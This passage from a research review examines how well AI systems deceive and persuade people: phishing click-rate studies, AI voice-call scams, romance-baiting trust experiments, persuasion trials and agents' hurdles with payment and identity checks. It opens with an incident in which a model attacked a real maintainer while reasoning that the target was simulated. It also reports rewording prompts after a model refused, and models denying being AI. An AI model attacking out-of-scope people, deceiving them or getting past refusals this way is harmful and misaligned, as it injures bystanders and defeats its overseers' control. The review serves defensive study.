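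A direct order helped a great deal. When the researchers added a section headed "do not attack", which repeated that the developers were real and out of scope, Mythos 5 continued in only three of 25 runs, down from 25. The researchers stress that three is too many, which is fair given how plain the order was. Still, the drop suggests that the lack of such an order, which AISI lists among the causes, was important. Telling the agent that the developers were not authorized targets had not been enough, and it apparently had to be told not to attack them.

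The researchers also examined the arguments Mythos 5 gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and judged 15 kinds clearly invalid. In the most common, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was a planted AI agent because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. Another argument was that a proper exercise would never require attacking a stranger, so the maintainer could not be one. This assumes that the attack was part of the exercise, which was the point in dispute.

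All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, a conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5 reached it more often the longer an attack went on, even though most of the evidence it encountered suggested that the maintainer had no link to the test. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish its task, but they had no access to training details and call their evidence indirect.

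There are two reasons for caution about these experiments. First, the replays were simulations, so a model that said the maintainer was simulated was in a sense correct, although Mythos 5 considered in only 9% of the replays whether its tool results were simulated. Second, both the reasoning and the answers come from the model under investigation. Anthropic had the same problem when it explained separate incidents in which its models attacked computer systems. In July it said the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

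Anthropic's public emphasis in the AISI case also changed. Its first statement, which Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), was about the need to discuss how to evaluate capable agents safely. By October it was calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

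So far, the only two detailed investigations have come from the organization that designed the test and the company that built the model. The two organizations shared findings with each other, and both have a stake in who is blamed. AISI says it is also giving METR the transcripts for an independent review. METR could check whether any agent with a correct prompt tried to deceive a person, which would help separate the effect of an impossible task from that of a difficult one.

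## How often people fall for emails written by AI

Researchers have sent thousands of AI-written test emails and counted the results. This lets them estimate a success rate, which nobody can do from the one maintainer who turned down Mythos 5's code. Some of the emails were ordinary phishing, in which many people get the same deceptive message. Others were spear phishing, which is tailored to the recipient and is what METR's agent attempted in 2023. In a typical experiment, researchers send a harmless imitation whose link leads to a page about the study, and they record the click rate, which is the share of recipients who open the link.

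### From an email address to a tailored message

Tailoring an email involves collecting public information about someone, condensing it into a profile, and writing a message that fits the profile. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues automated all three steps in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, presented in August 2026, starting with only work email addresses. Their program searched the web for each address and kept the text of the first five results. One language model picked out the text about the address's owner, and another used it to write a profile with the person's name, employer and interests. A third model chose the most suitable of 12 invented senders, and a version of that model with extra training wrote a short email from that sender. Most of the emails were about university matters such as conferences, seminars and possible collaborations.

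The search can find the wrong person, as METR's agent did in 2023. For *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a similar tool and checked the profiles it produced. The tool found the right person and enough information in 88% of cases, the right person but little useful information in 8%, and the wrong person in 4%. Its task was easier than the METR agent's because the participants had told the researchers their university and field.

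### The test on 7,741 university employees

Czybik and colleagues ran their experiment at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, as part of the university's regular phishing training. The search found public information on 4,010 of the 7,741 employees. Of these, 3,310 got an email tailored by AI, and 100, chosen at random, got one that a researcher had tailored by hand. The other 600, and everyone without public information, got a generic email, either a password notice written by a person or a survey invitation written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

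| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper reports a 10.0% click rate for the emails tailored by AI, which it calculates from the 3,310 emails sent. It calculates the other three rates from emails delivered, and on that basis the rate for the AI-tailored emails is 10.4%.

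The two generic emails did about equally well, so AI authorship made no difference by itself. Tailoring helped, but probably by less than the published summaries suggest. The paper says that tailoring "almost triples" the click rate and gives a factor of 2.74, which seems to also count the 99 hand-tailored emails. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, gives the factor as "three times" at the top and 2.4 further down.

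All these ratios compare different kinds of people. About 85% of the delivered generic emails went to employees with no public information, who may use their accounts less or differ in other ways. To check for this, the researchers had also sent generic emails to the 600 employees with public information, who clicked on 32 of the 547 delivered, or 5.9%. Among these employees, emails tailored by AI were clicked about 1.8 times as often as generic ones, though with only 32 clicks on the generic emails, the true factor could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.5. Some of the difference may also come from the subject of the emails, because the password notice resembled ones the university had used in earlier training. Maroni (2026), a thesis from Milan, also found substantially more clicks on personalized AI emails than on a generic one, so it is fairly certain that tailoring increases clicks.

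The emails tailored by hand did much better. A senior phishing researcher spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing, using the same kind of information and the same invented senders as the AI system. With 99 recipients, the true rate could lie between about 17% and 34%, still clearly above 10%. Better models could in principle exceed this rate, which Czybik and colleagues call an upper bound, because one person spending seven minutes per email is not the limit of what is possible.

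Two features of the test probably lowered the AI's click rate. It used small open models that run on a single graphics card, and in a small side trial ChatGPT produced better profiles. The university had also announced the exercise a week ahead, with links to training material and advice to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues cite another experiment in which people who got no such warning clicked more often.

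The rate may also have been higher because the university put the sending server on its spam filter's list of trusted senders, so the filter could not stop any of the emails. When the researchers checked the filter separately, it flagged one email out of 3,949. If it would treat an unknown sender the same way, the exemption made little difference. Filters catch a much larger share of ordinary phishing. At the American university studied in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024), automatic filters detected 18,693 phishing attempts in 60 days and missed 934.

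### When more detail helps

People who received AI-tailored emails were least likely to click when the system had the most information about them. Czybik and colleagues split the recipients into three groups by the length of their profiles. The click rate was 12.7% for short profiles, 12.1% for medium ones and 6.3% for long ones.

The researchers' explanation is that a model given a lot of material paraphrases it and drifts off the subject, so the email contains fewer recognizable facts. Their measurements support this only weakly. In the group with long profiles, 70% of the emails had almost none of the profile's most common words, compared with 62% to 65% in the other groups, which is a small difference next to a halving of the click rate.

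People with long profiles clicked on generic emails as often as people with short profiles did, with 10 clicks from 183 deliveries in each group across the two generic emails combined. This suggests that people with a large public presence aren't simply more careful. Ten clicks are too few to settle the matter, though, and a well-known professor may be tired of conference invitations in particular. Still, for people with long profiles, tailored emails did little better than generic ones (6.3% against 5.5%).

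*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) looked at the effect of detail more directly, with a survey of 180 working adults in the United States. Participants supplied facts about their jobs, and GPT-4o wrote each of them eight phishing emails, two at each of four levels of detail. For each email, they chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete it or report it.

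| What the model knew | Share of answers choosing to open the link |
|---|---|
| Workplace | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker's name and a shared project | 43.0% |

Only the last level differed clearly from the first. The accuracy of personal details seems to matter more than their number, because about a third of participants' comments on them were negative, usually where a detail was wrong or vague. One participant rejected a message about lesson plans because "I don't do lesson plans". Accuracy may also explain why the survey and Braunschweig results differ. The survey participants gave the model correct information by typing in the facts themselves, whereas the Braunschweig system had to extract them from web pages.

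Participants knew that every message was simulated phishing, saw no genuine emails and could not choose to ignore a message, so the percentages are not click rates. They still chose to open the link 37% of the time, which suggests that many were judging how good the email was rather than predicting what they would do. The comparison between levels is more informative, since the same people rated all four.

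Among answers other than choosing the link, the share that were to report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, and the share that were to delete it rose from 14% to 20%. If people behave this way at work, a well-tailored email is also less likely to alert the security team, and the sender can try a colleague next.

### A click rate of 54%

In a much smaller experiment, Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and university mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or donation. The participants agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. One group got a lightly adapted spam email about a research workshop. Another got an email written by human experts, inviting them to a research project. For the other two groups, GPT-4o researched each person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the email. In one of these two groups,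 the researchers could correct the email before it was sent.

The paper was published in 2026, but its emails date from 2024. The counts below follow from its percentages.

| Email | Clicked | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

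A confidence interval shows which true rates fit the result reasonably well. For a click rate p among n people, Wilson's formula gives

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 14 clicks from 26 people, this comes to 53% plus or minus 18 percentage points. The true rate for the AI emails could therefore be about one in three or more than two in three.

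The experiment shows that the AI emails beat the adapted spam, but not that AI performed "on par" with human experts, because the data would also fit a gap of more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The human benchmark also has two problems. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a new one for each person, and a formatting mistake turned a long stretch of text into a link in 11 of the experts' 24 copies. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. That difference may be due to chance, but if the mistake drew clicks, the email the experts intended to send would have had a click rate below the measured 54%.

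The figure has since been repeated without its sample size. *SoK*, a review of the field by Chen, Wu and colleagues, cites an industry report for click rates of up to 54% in "AI-enabled phishing operations", compared with roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. These numbers are so close to Heiding's that they probably come from that study's two groups of 26 people.

### Why the two experiments differ fivefold

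Chance alone cannot explain the gap between 54% and 10%, since even the bottom of the 54% interval is more than three times the Braunschweig rate. Generic emails, which involved no tailoring, drew clicks from 12% of Heiding's participants and 5.9% of the Braunschweig employees with public information. If that twofold gap reflects differences in the people and the setting, the quality of the tailored emails would account for the remaining factor of about two and a half. This estimate is rough because the 12% comes from three clicks.

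The obvious differences between the two settings are how people were recruited and warned. Heiding's participants had volunteered, had described their field of work and were expecting emails based on that description. The Braunschweig employees were included without volunteering, could not opt out and were expecting phishing.

Heiding and colleagues generated their emails with much stronger models than the Braunschweig system used, and with long instructions that drew on research into persuasion. Their emails also suited the participants, many of whom were students or researchers. One participant said they clicked because they were looking for a job. The Braunschweig system's emails also had to appeal to administrators and technicians, even though its senders were designed for academic life.

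The Braunschweig figure is the better starting point for an organization that wants to know how its own staff would react, because it comes from thousands of employees reading their ordinary work email. It is probably too low if staff have had no recent warning or the attacker has a better model.

Both experiments took place at universities, where strangers commonly send invitations and staff pages list people's interests. A company may publish less about its payments clerks, but those clerks expect invoices from strangers. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) points out that most click-rate studies cover a single organization. To avoid that limitation, the study sent 68,743 test emails across 36 organizations.

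### What the emails cost

Writing emails for all 4,010 people with public information cost Czybik and colleagues about $120, or $0.03 each. They spent $20 on web searches and about $100 on renting a graphics card for about 50 hours. The 100 emails written by hand took 11 hours and 40 minutes.

Cost per click is a fairer comparison, because the human's emails were more effective. Each click on the AI's emails cost about 30 cents. Each click on the human's emails cost about $17 at the average American wage of $34.55 an hour. At the global average of $2.25 an hour, it would cost about $1.10, although few people with a senior researcher's skills work for that wage.

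Volume may matter more than price. In the time the researcher took to write 100 emails, which got 24 clicks, an AI model running on one graphics card could write about 930, which would get about 93 clicks at the measured rate. An attacker can also rent more graphics cards far more easily than hire more experts.

Heiding and colleagues put the cost of their AI emails at about four cents each, plus a cent for the sending address. Researching and writing one by hand took 34 minutes, while having a person check the AI's work took under three minutes per email. This checking barely changed the click rate, but the groups of about 25 people were too small to reliably detect a moderate benefit.

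The researchers also estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable. They multiply the click rate by the average payoff from a successful attack, which they take to be $136, and by the probability that a click leads to a payoff. Nobody has a credible figure for that probability, so they substitute the rates at which visitors to commercial websites become customers, from 0.6% to 7.9%. Depending on the rate they use, the number of targets needed to recover the cost of building the system ranges from about 2,800 to 46,000.

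A weaker but safer conclusion is that attackers may not need a click rate anywhere near 54% to make tailored email worth sending. With a click rate of 10% and the lowest of the borrowed probabilities, an email still earns about eight cents on average and costs five. This estimate relies on the $136 figure and leaves out the cost of building the system and the work that follows a click.

### What happens after a click

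Someone who opens a link has not necessarily lost anything. They may close the page, notice the wrong address or refuse to type in a password. Most experiments only count clicks, because doing so is easy and causes little harm.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that AI-written emails "compromised" 11% of 108 older volunteers, which means only that 12 people opened a link and saw an explanation of the study. Each volunteer had received up to three emails, 268 in all, so the click rate per email was 4.5%. The rate per person rises with the number of emails sent, so it is not comparable with the per-email rates from Braunschweig.

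Bethany and colleagues tested about 9,000 university employees and recorded separately who opened the email, who clicked and who entered login details. They found AI-written emails about as effective as those written by communications professionals. They also cite a study of real phishing sites in which at least 7.42% of visitors gave up their credentials. If the same share of the Braunschweig recipients who clicked had done so, about eight in every thousand recipients would have given up a password. The true number could well be higher, because someone who believes a tailored email may also believe the page it links to. The organization's other checks might still keep out an attacker who has a password.

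Click rates are also a poor guide to how often gatekeepers would comply. People open links all day without much thought, whereas changing a supplier's bank details or resetting a colleague's password is a deliberate act that often follows a procedure. A single email would presumably succeed less often at getting someone to do either. But these experiments did not measure what happens when the sender writes back, and a real deceiver can answer questions and keep trying.

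### The missing tests of newer models

No published click test appears to have used a leading model from 2026. Heiding and Lermen's study of older people used the most recent chatbots, which were 2025 systems, and their emails were not based on research about each recipient. Clicks ranged from none in 40 emails by DeepSeek's model to eight in 91 by Meta's, but the total of 12 clicks is too small to rank the models.

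One reason for the gap is ethical. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had volunteers rate AI-written emails instead of sending the emails to their targets, because a direct test "raises substantial ethical concerns". Ratings are safer to collect, but they have the same weakness as the stated intentions in the survey by Francia and colleagues.

Older results give some evidence that AI-written phishing emails have improved. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier experiment led by Heiding with 112 participants, click rates were 30% to 44% for GPT-4's emails and 69% to 79% for emails that people designed using a set of persuasion rules. In the later experiment, both rates were 54%. The rate for AI emails rose, but most of the gap closed because the rate for human-designed emails fell, which may have more to do with the particular emails and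 participants than with progress in AI.

Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, has compared AI-written and human-written phishing emails over a longer period. According to SecurityWeek, its AI-written emails were 31% less effective than those of its human experts in 2023 and 24% more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* describes a pool of 2.5 million users, so the sample is large enough. But the company benefits from alarming results, and in one of its two tasks the AI improved on attacks that humans had already written, so that task did not measure how well the AI writes attacks on its own.

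As models improve, better prose will probably make their emails only slightly more effective, since generic AI-written emails already did as well as human-written ones in Braunschweig. Models have more room to improve at finding the right person, choosing the most relevant fact and inventing a reason to write that fits the recipient's job. The researcher who tailored emails by hand had the same kind of public information as the small models and got more than twice their click rate.

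## How often people comply in calls and long conversations with AI

In a conversation, unlike in a single message, an agent can build trust before it asks for anything, answer doubts as they arise and change its story when someone resists. But each answer is also another claim that the other person can check, so a deceiver has more chances to make a mistake.

Experiments on conversations often report the compliance rate, the share of people who do what the deceiver asks. This is closer to what an organization needs to know than a click rate is. But researchers cannot ethically take people's real passwords or savings, so what participants give away is nearly always fictional or worth little.

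### AI callers and an invented company

Vishing is phishing by voice call. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes ViKing, a system that made such calls without a human caller. Software turned the other person's speech into text, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote a reply, and a synthetic voice read it out. The model refused when the researchers plainly asked it to deceive people, so they reworded the instructions. Like METR's phishing test, the experiment therefore measures ability rather than inclination, and the model it tested dates from 2023.

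The 240 participants, recruited online, each played a secretary at an invented company. Each had a page of company information, some public and some protected, and took three calls. Two calls were harmless, such as one from a courier who needed the address. The third caller posed as a partner company's chief executive, as IT support or as the personnel department, and asked for the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number. All the protected information was fictional.

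The researchers tested four groups of 60 people, giving each group a stronger warning than the one before. The counts below for the two middle groups are derived from the paper's breakdown of failed calls.

| What participants heard beforehand | Disclosed | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act professionally | 46 of 60 | 77% | 65% to 86% |
| Also: don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 | 58% | 46% to 70% |
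| Also: examples of such information, including passwords | 23 of 60 | 38% | 27% to 51% |
| Also: callers have deceived this company before | 20 of 60 | 33% | 23% to 46% |

The fall from 77% to 33% is much too large to be chance, although the difference between the last two groups could easily be chance. The groups took part one after another, without random assignment, but timing alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of 44 percentage points.

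People gave out some kinds of information more often than others. Across all four groups, 49 of 80 disclosed the chief executive's number, 40 of 80 the social security number and 35 of 80 the password. Even in the group with the strongest warning, six of the 20 people who were asked for the password disclosed it.

Of the 116 people who disclosed nothing, 48 deflected the request rather than flatly refusing, for example by offering to transfer the call to a colleague or asking the caller to email the company's general address. The bot then hung up. Someone who follows such a routine does not have to work out whether the caller is lying.

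Successful calls lasted 92 seconds on average and unsuccessful ones about 127. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that a longer call gives people more time to notice something wrong. Success could also have shortened the calls, because the bot hung up once it succeeded, while people who raised objections kept the call going.

The bot improvised when people questioned it, but this did not always help. One participant asked whether the caller knew the chief executive's name. The bot had not looked it up, so it invented a name and a history of meetings, and the participant ended the call.

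These percentages do not carry over directly to a real office. The participants' role was to be helpful to callers, and they had nothing to lose, whereas a real secretary might be fired for a mistake and would know the chief executive and perhaps the people in the personnel department. But few real employees are warned about deceptive callers minutes before the phone rings. The downward trend is more reliable than any single rate. The experiment had no human callers, so it cannot show whether the AI did better or worse than a human fraudster would have.

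Each deceptive call cost about $0.39, and each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on the warning people had received. That cost per success is only about two to four times the $0.30 that Czybik and colleagues paid for each click on an AI-written email, and a successful call obtained the information itself rather than just a click.

### Calls about real debts

No newer published experiment appears to have had an AI call employees at their actual jobs and try to deceive them. The best evidence from calls with real stakes comes from debt collection, where the request is honest. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied calls to people who were late in repaying consumer loans. The study, which included a randomized experiment, found that AI callers were substantially less effective than human callers at getting borrowers to pay.

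Switching from AI to human callers six days after the missed payment closed much but not all of the gap. A year later, borrowers first called by an AI had repaid 1% less of the original late payment than borrowers called only by humans. They were also more likely to miss later payments. Choi and colleagues' explanation is that the AI is less able to get borrowers to make promises they feel bound to keep.

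This suggests that ViKing's high success rates owed a lot to participants having nothing at stake. Repaying a debt costs money, and borrowers could put it off. Still, the weakness may matter less in social engineering, because an attacker can get a password during the call, while a debt collector needs the borrower to keep a promise afterward. The calls also took place before March 2025, and voice systems may have improved since.

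### Whether people can hear the difference

After the calls, 56% of ViKing's participants said they had suspected an AI from the beginning, and another 26% said they had suspected one after a few exchanges. Only nine of the 240 said they had never suspected it. But the researchers asked this after revealing that the callers were AI, so some people probably remembered more suspicion than they had felt.

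If the answers are roughly right, many people complied despite suspecting a machine. All but 43 participants said they suspected an AI within the first few exchanges, and 124 disclosed protected information, so at least 81 of those who disclosed it also reported this suspicion. They may have assumed that a legitimate company was using an automated caller.

Participants most often said they recognized the AI by its unnatural voice, followed by its lack of emotion and slow replies. Short recordings remove the clue of slow replies. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people in the United States 16 scam-call openings of 10 to 15 seconds each. Synthetic voices read half of them, and human speakers read the same scripts for the other half. Listeners labeled each clip "AI", "human" or "unsure".

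Listeners correctly identified clips as AI or human 37.5% of the time, which Bhatti and colleagues describe as worse than chance. That overstates the result, because the researchers counted "unsure" as wrong but took 50% as the chance level. If a quarter of the answers were "unsure", for example, guessing on the rest would give an average score of 37.5%. A better reading is that listeners couldn't tell the difference. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips.

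Many listeners said they took "um", pauses and small stumbles as signs of a person, which helps explain their mistakes, because the researchers had written the same stumbles into the scripts for both the human and the AI voices. The nine listeners who had taken part in security awareness programs misjudged 9.6 clips on average, compared with 10 for the whole group.

The study used only two synthetic voices and two human speakers, so the result could depend on how those four happened to sound. The synthetic voices were also generic, whereas a criminal may copy a particular colleague, as happened in the video call used to defraud the engineering firm Arup. Even so, a company would be unwise to rely on staff to recognize a synthetic voice by ear.

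### A week of friendly messages

In romance-baiting, a fraudster befriends a stranger through weeks or months of online messages, then steers them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations, many of them victims of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% worked on finding targets and winning their trust. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, for example to translate messages and draft replies.

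To find out whether an AI could do the trust-building alone, the researchers ran an experiment with 22 participants, most of them from a university community. They told participants that they would get to know two people by text over seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was actually an AI agent, built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that kept a record of earlier chats and could restart stalled conversations. The other was a person recruited at the university and given six hours of training in scammers' methods.

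At the end of the week, participants filled in standard trust questionnaires. They trusted the AI more overall. If people trusted both partners equally, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about seven times in a thousand (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and for feeling connected. The AI also scored higher on reliability and on trust in online communication, but chance could more easily explain those gaps.

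On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten of the 22 people (46%), and the human persuaded four (18%).

Those numbers are too small to establish that the AI was better at getting compliance. Each participant dealt with both partners, so the result of the correct test depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six people installed only the AI's app and none installed only the human's. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If nobody installed both, the split is ten to four, and that probability rises to 18%. The AI's compliance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 65%.

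The AI and the human partners also recommended different apps. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, and some people may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were beginners, as Gressel and colleagues acknowledge, and had less practice than a real scammer. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, reportedly for unrelated reasons. If none of them would have installed the app the AI recommended, the share of people who did so would fall to 31%.

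The trust result is stronger, and it shows that an AI could pass as a friend for a week. Some participants had doubts, but nearly all of them concluded that their partner was human, sometimes after a simple excuse. The AI once forgot a participant's name and blamed its bad memory, an excuse much harder to check than the name of a chief executive.

When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. Gressel and colleagues attribute the high score to hindsight. The result also suggests that there had been clues all week but participants had no reason to look for them.

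Installing a free app is a much smaller commitment than handing over savings, and scam operations treat the two differently. Insiders said that senior staff take over to ask for money, because that stage is too important to automate.

### Persuasion measured in money and signatures

Much larger experiments have tested whether AI can persuade people to do something for an honest cause. They randomly assign thousands of people to different conversations, so researchers can measure how much the conversation changed what people did. They do not measure social engineering directly, because they involve no false identity.

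*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the best trial involving money. Participants chatted by text for about ten minutes with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, without learning whether their partner was human. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Afterwards, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group that had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

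The AI's lead over the canvassers came more from larger donations than from additional donors. The share of participants who donated anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI. For an organization, this smaller difference is probably the better guide, because gatekeepers such as help-desk workers usually make yes-or-no decisions, like whether to reset a password.

When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI's nor the canvassers' conversations had a detectable effect on how much people donated. Fraud could still succeed even if the effect is short-lived, because it needs only one transfer.

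*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials by an overlapping team in which AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations averaged about seven minutes. They raised the share who signed, the main outcome, by 12.8 percentage points in the first trial, with 8,000 people, and 19.7 points in the second, with 9,950. Donations to the organizations behind the petitions rose by only eight pence on average in the first trial.

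All these figures are increases over a control group, since some people would install an app or sign a petition without any persuasion. They cannot be compared with ViKing's 33% or the 46% in the romance-baiting study, which are total compliance rates.

The increase in signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. The AI was apparently better at getting sympathetic people to act than at winning over opponents. If the same holds at work, an agent would more easily persuade someone whose job is to help callers than someone whose job is to question them.

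### Facts, rapport and personal details

An AI can present far more facts in ten minutes than a person can type, and this seems to explain most of its advantage in changing opinions. In other experiments from the study with the canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with elite competitive debaters on policy questions. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Even after coaching, the debaters shifted people's agreement 4.1 points less than the AI did on a 100-point scale. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage disappeared.

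Claims did not have to be true to persuade people. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted opinion change better than the number of accurate claims did. When more of the claims were false, participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

Getting people to act seems to work differently from changing their opinions. In the petition trials, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies, including appeals to emotion, asking for small commitments first and making a concrete plan. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for producing signatures, at 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies produced the most signatures, at 23.7 points. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. However, one trial had only eight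 strategies and the other had only 15 combinations of model and approach, so the analysis could have missed a moderate relationship between opinion change and signatures.

The donation trial doesn't settle what makes people act. The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but they didn't test a slowed-down version. Participants also rated the AI above the canvassers on everything they were asked about, including empathy, so the ratings may just reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

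If AI's advantage comes largely from speed, much of it should disappear on the phone, where nobody can take in 300 words in a second. The weak results in debt collection fit this, but spoken conversation differs from text in other ways that could also explain them.

The evidence for rapport comes mainly from the romance-baiting study, in which participants described the AI as a good listener and typically sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. But the AI was available all day, while the human partners were messaging as part of their jobs. Participants may have liked that availability as much as anything the AI wrote.

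It is less clear how much personalization helps. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that AI-written donation appeals could outperform human-written ones, but cautions that personalization helps only when it is accurate and may backfire when it does not fit the reader. Wrong details in phishing emails had much the same effect on Francia and colleagues' participants. In a conversation, an agent could ask questions and correct its mistakes, but none of these trials isolates the effect of doing so.

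The choice of technique may matter less than getting someone to talk at all. All eight strategies in the petition trials worked, with only 7.5 points between the best and the worst. But the participants were paid to stay in the conversation, so the trials don't show how hard it is to get someone to talk.

### Telling people that they face an AI

Labeling a chatbot as "AI" barely reduces how much it persuades people. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy. The bot behaved the same way for everyone, but participants saw different information around the chat.

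| What participants saw | Average shift towards the bot's position (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the bot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

At least 98% of people in every group already knew that they had been talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. Labels also made no difference in an experiment where people could not easily have known that an AI wrote what they read. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. They told some people that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, yet opinions shifted about equally in all three groups.

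Revealing the bot's aim and instructions halved its effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the position it would argue for, its method and its instructions to hide its goal all at once, so it is unclear which part mattered. A vaguer warning may not be enough. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a trial in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot designed to flatter them. Warnings about the flattery made people think the chatbot was less objective, but had limited effect on how far they followed its advice. Such warnings describe a general tendency, which is less useful than knowing the chatbot's specific aim.

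These experiments measured opinions and advice, but a label might matter more for requests. According to the literature review in *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a bot's identity did affect how people responded in donation studies.

An AI label should matter even more when a request depends on a pretext. The merits of a policy argument don't depend on who makes it, but a help desk has no reason to help a caller who claims to be a locked-out colleague once it knows the caller is an AI. None of these trials tested that situation. The ViKing results also suggest that labels have limits, because many participants who said they had suspected an AI still answered its questions. Admitting to being an AI also wouldn't hurt a caller that claims to be the company's own automated assistant.

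Gressel and colleagues told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to keep up a human persona, then asked each one 100 times, in various wordings, whether it was an AI. None ever admitted it. Criminals can ignore laws that require AI systems to identify themselves, so an employee dealing with a criminal's agent needs a warning from another source. *Whale You Go Green?* cites research in which people rarely noticed manipulative turns in a conversation, but complied less when a warning appeared at the moment it was needed.

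## How AI agents get money and labor from people

An AI agent that has money can often pay people for help instead of tricking them into it. To hire someone, it needs funds, an account to pay from, an identity that banks and websites accept, a way to reach workers, and a way to check that they did the job. An agent on its own can get stuck at several points, because banks require identity documents, websites require a phone number or a solved CAPTCHA, and workers can turn the job down. In most real cases so far, a company or a volunteer has supplied what the agent lacked.

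### Where agents get stuck

Kinniment and colleagues tested some of these steps in 2023 with four agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude.

| Task | Agents that completed it |
|---|---|
| Set up a Bitcoin wallet that can send and receive payments | 0 of 4 |
| Make a phone call, with a calling account provided | 2 of 4 |
| Find two people who recently joined a company, and their email addresses | 0 of 4 |
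| Count the dogs in a picture, using software or by delegating the task to people | 0 of 4 |

None of these tasks required identity documents, and the agents failed mostly for technical reasons. One created a wallet but could not work out how to access its credentials. In the picture task, all four agents got stuck on the software. Agents can now complete much longer technical tasks, so these results are mainly of historical interest. Checks that companies designed to keep software out are a different kind of obstacle.

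AI agents in the AI Village, a project run by AI Digest, have run into many of those checks. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and the agents share a goal and a group chat that human visitors can join. In 2025 they tried to organize an event for 100 people in San Francisco. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, some websites required a phone number or personal identification, and most of the agents could not solve CAPTCHAs that involved picking out images. The Claude models also tended to hesitate before declaring they were not robots. One agent's event invitation failed when the site required a code sent by text message.

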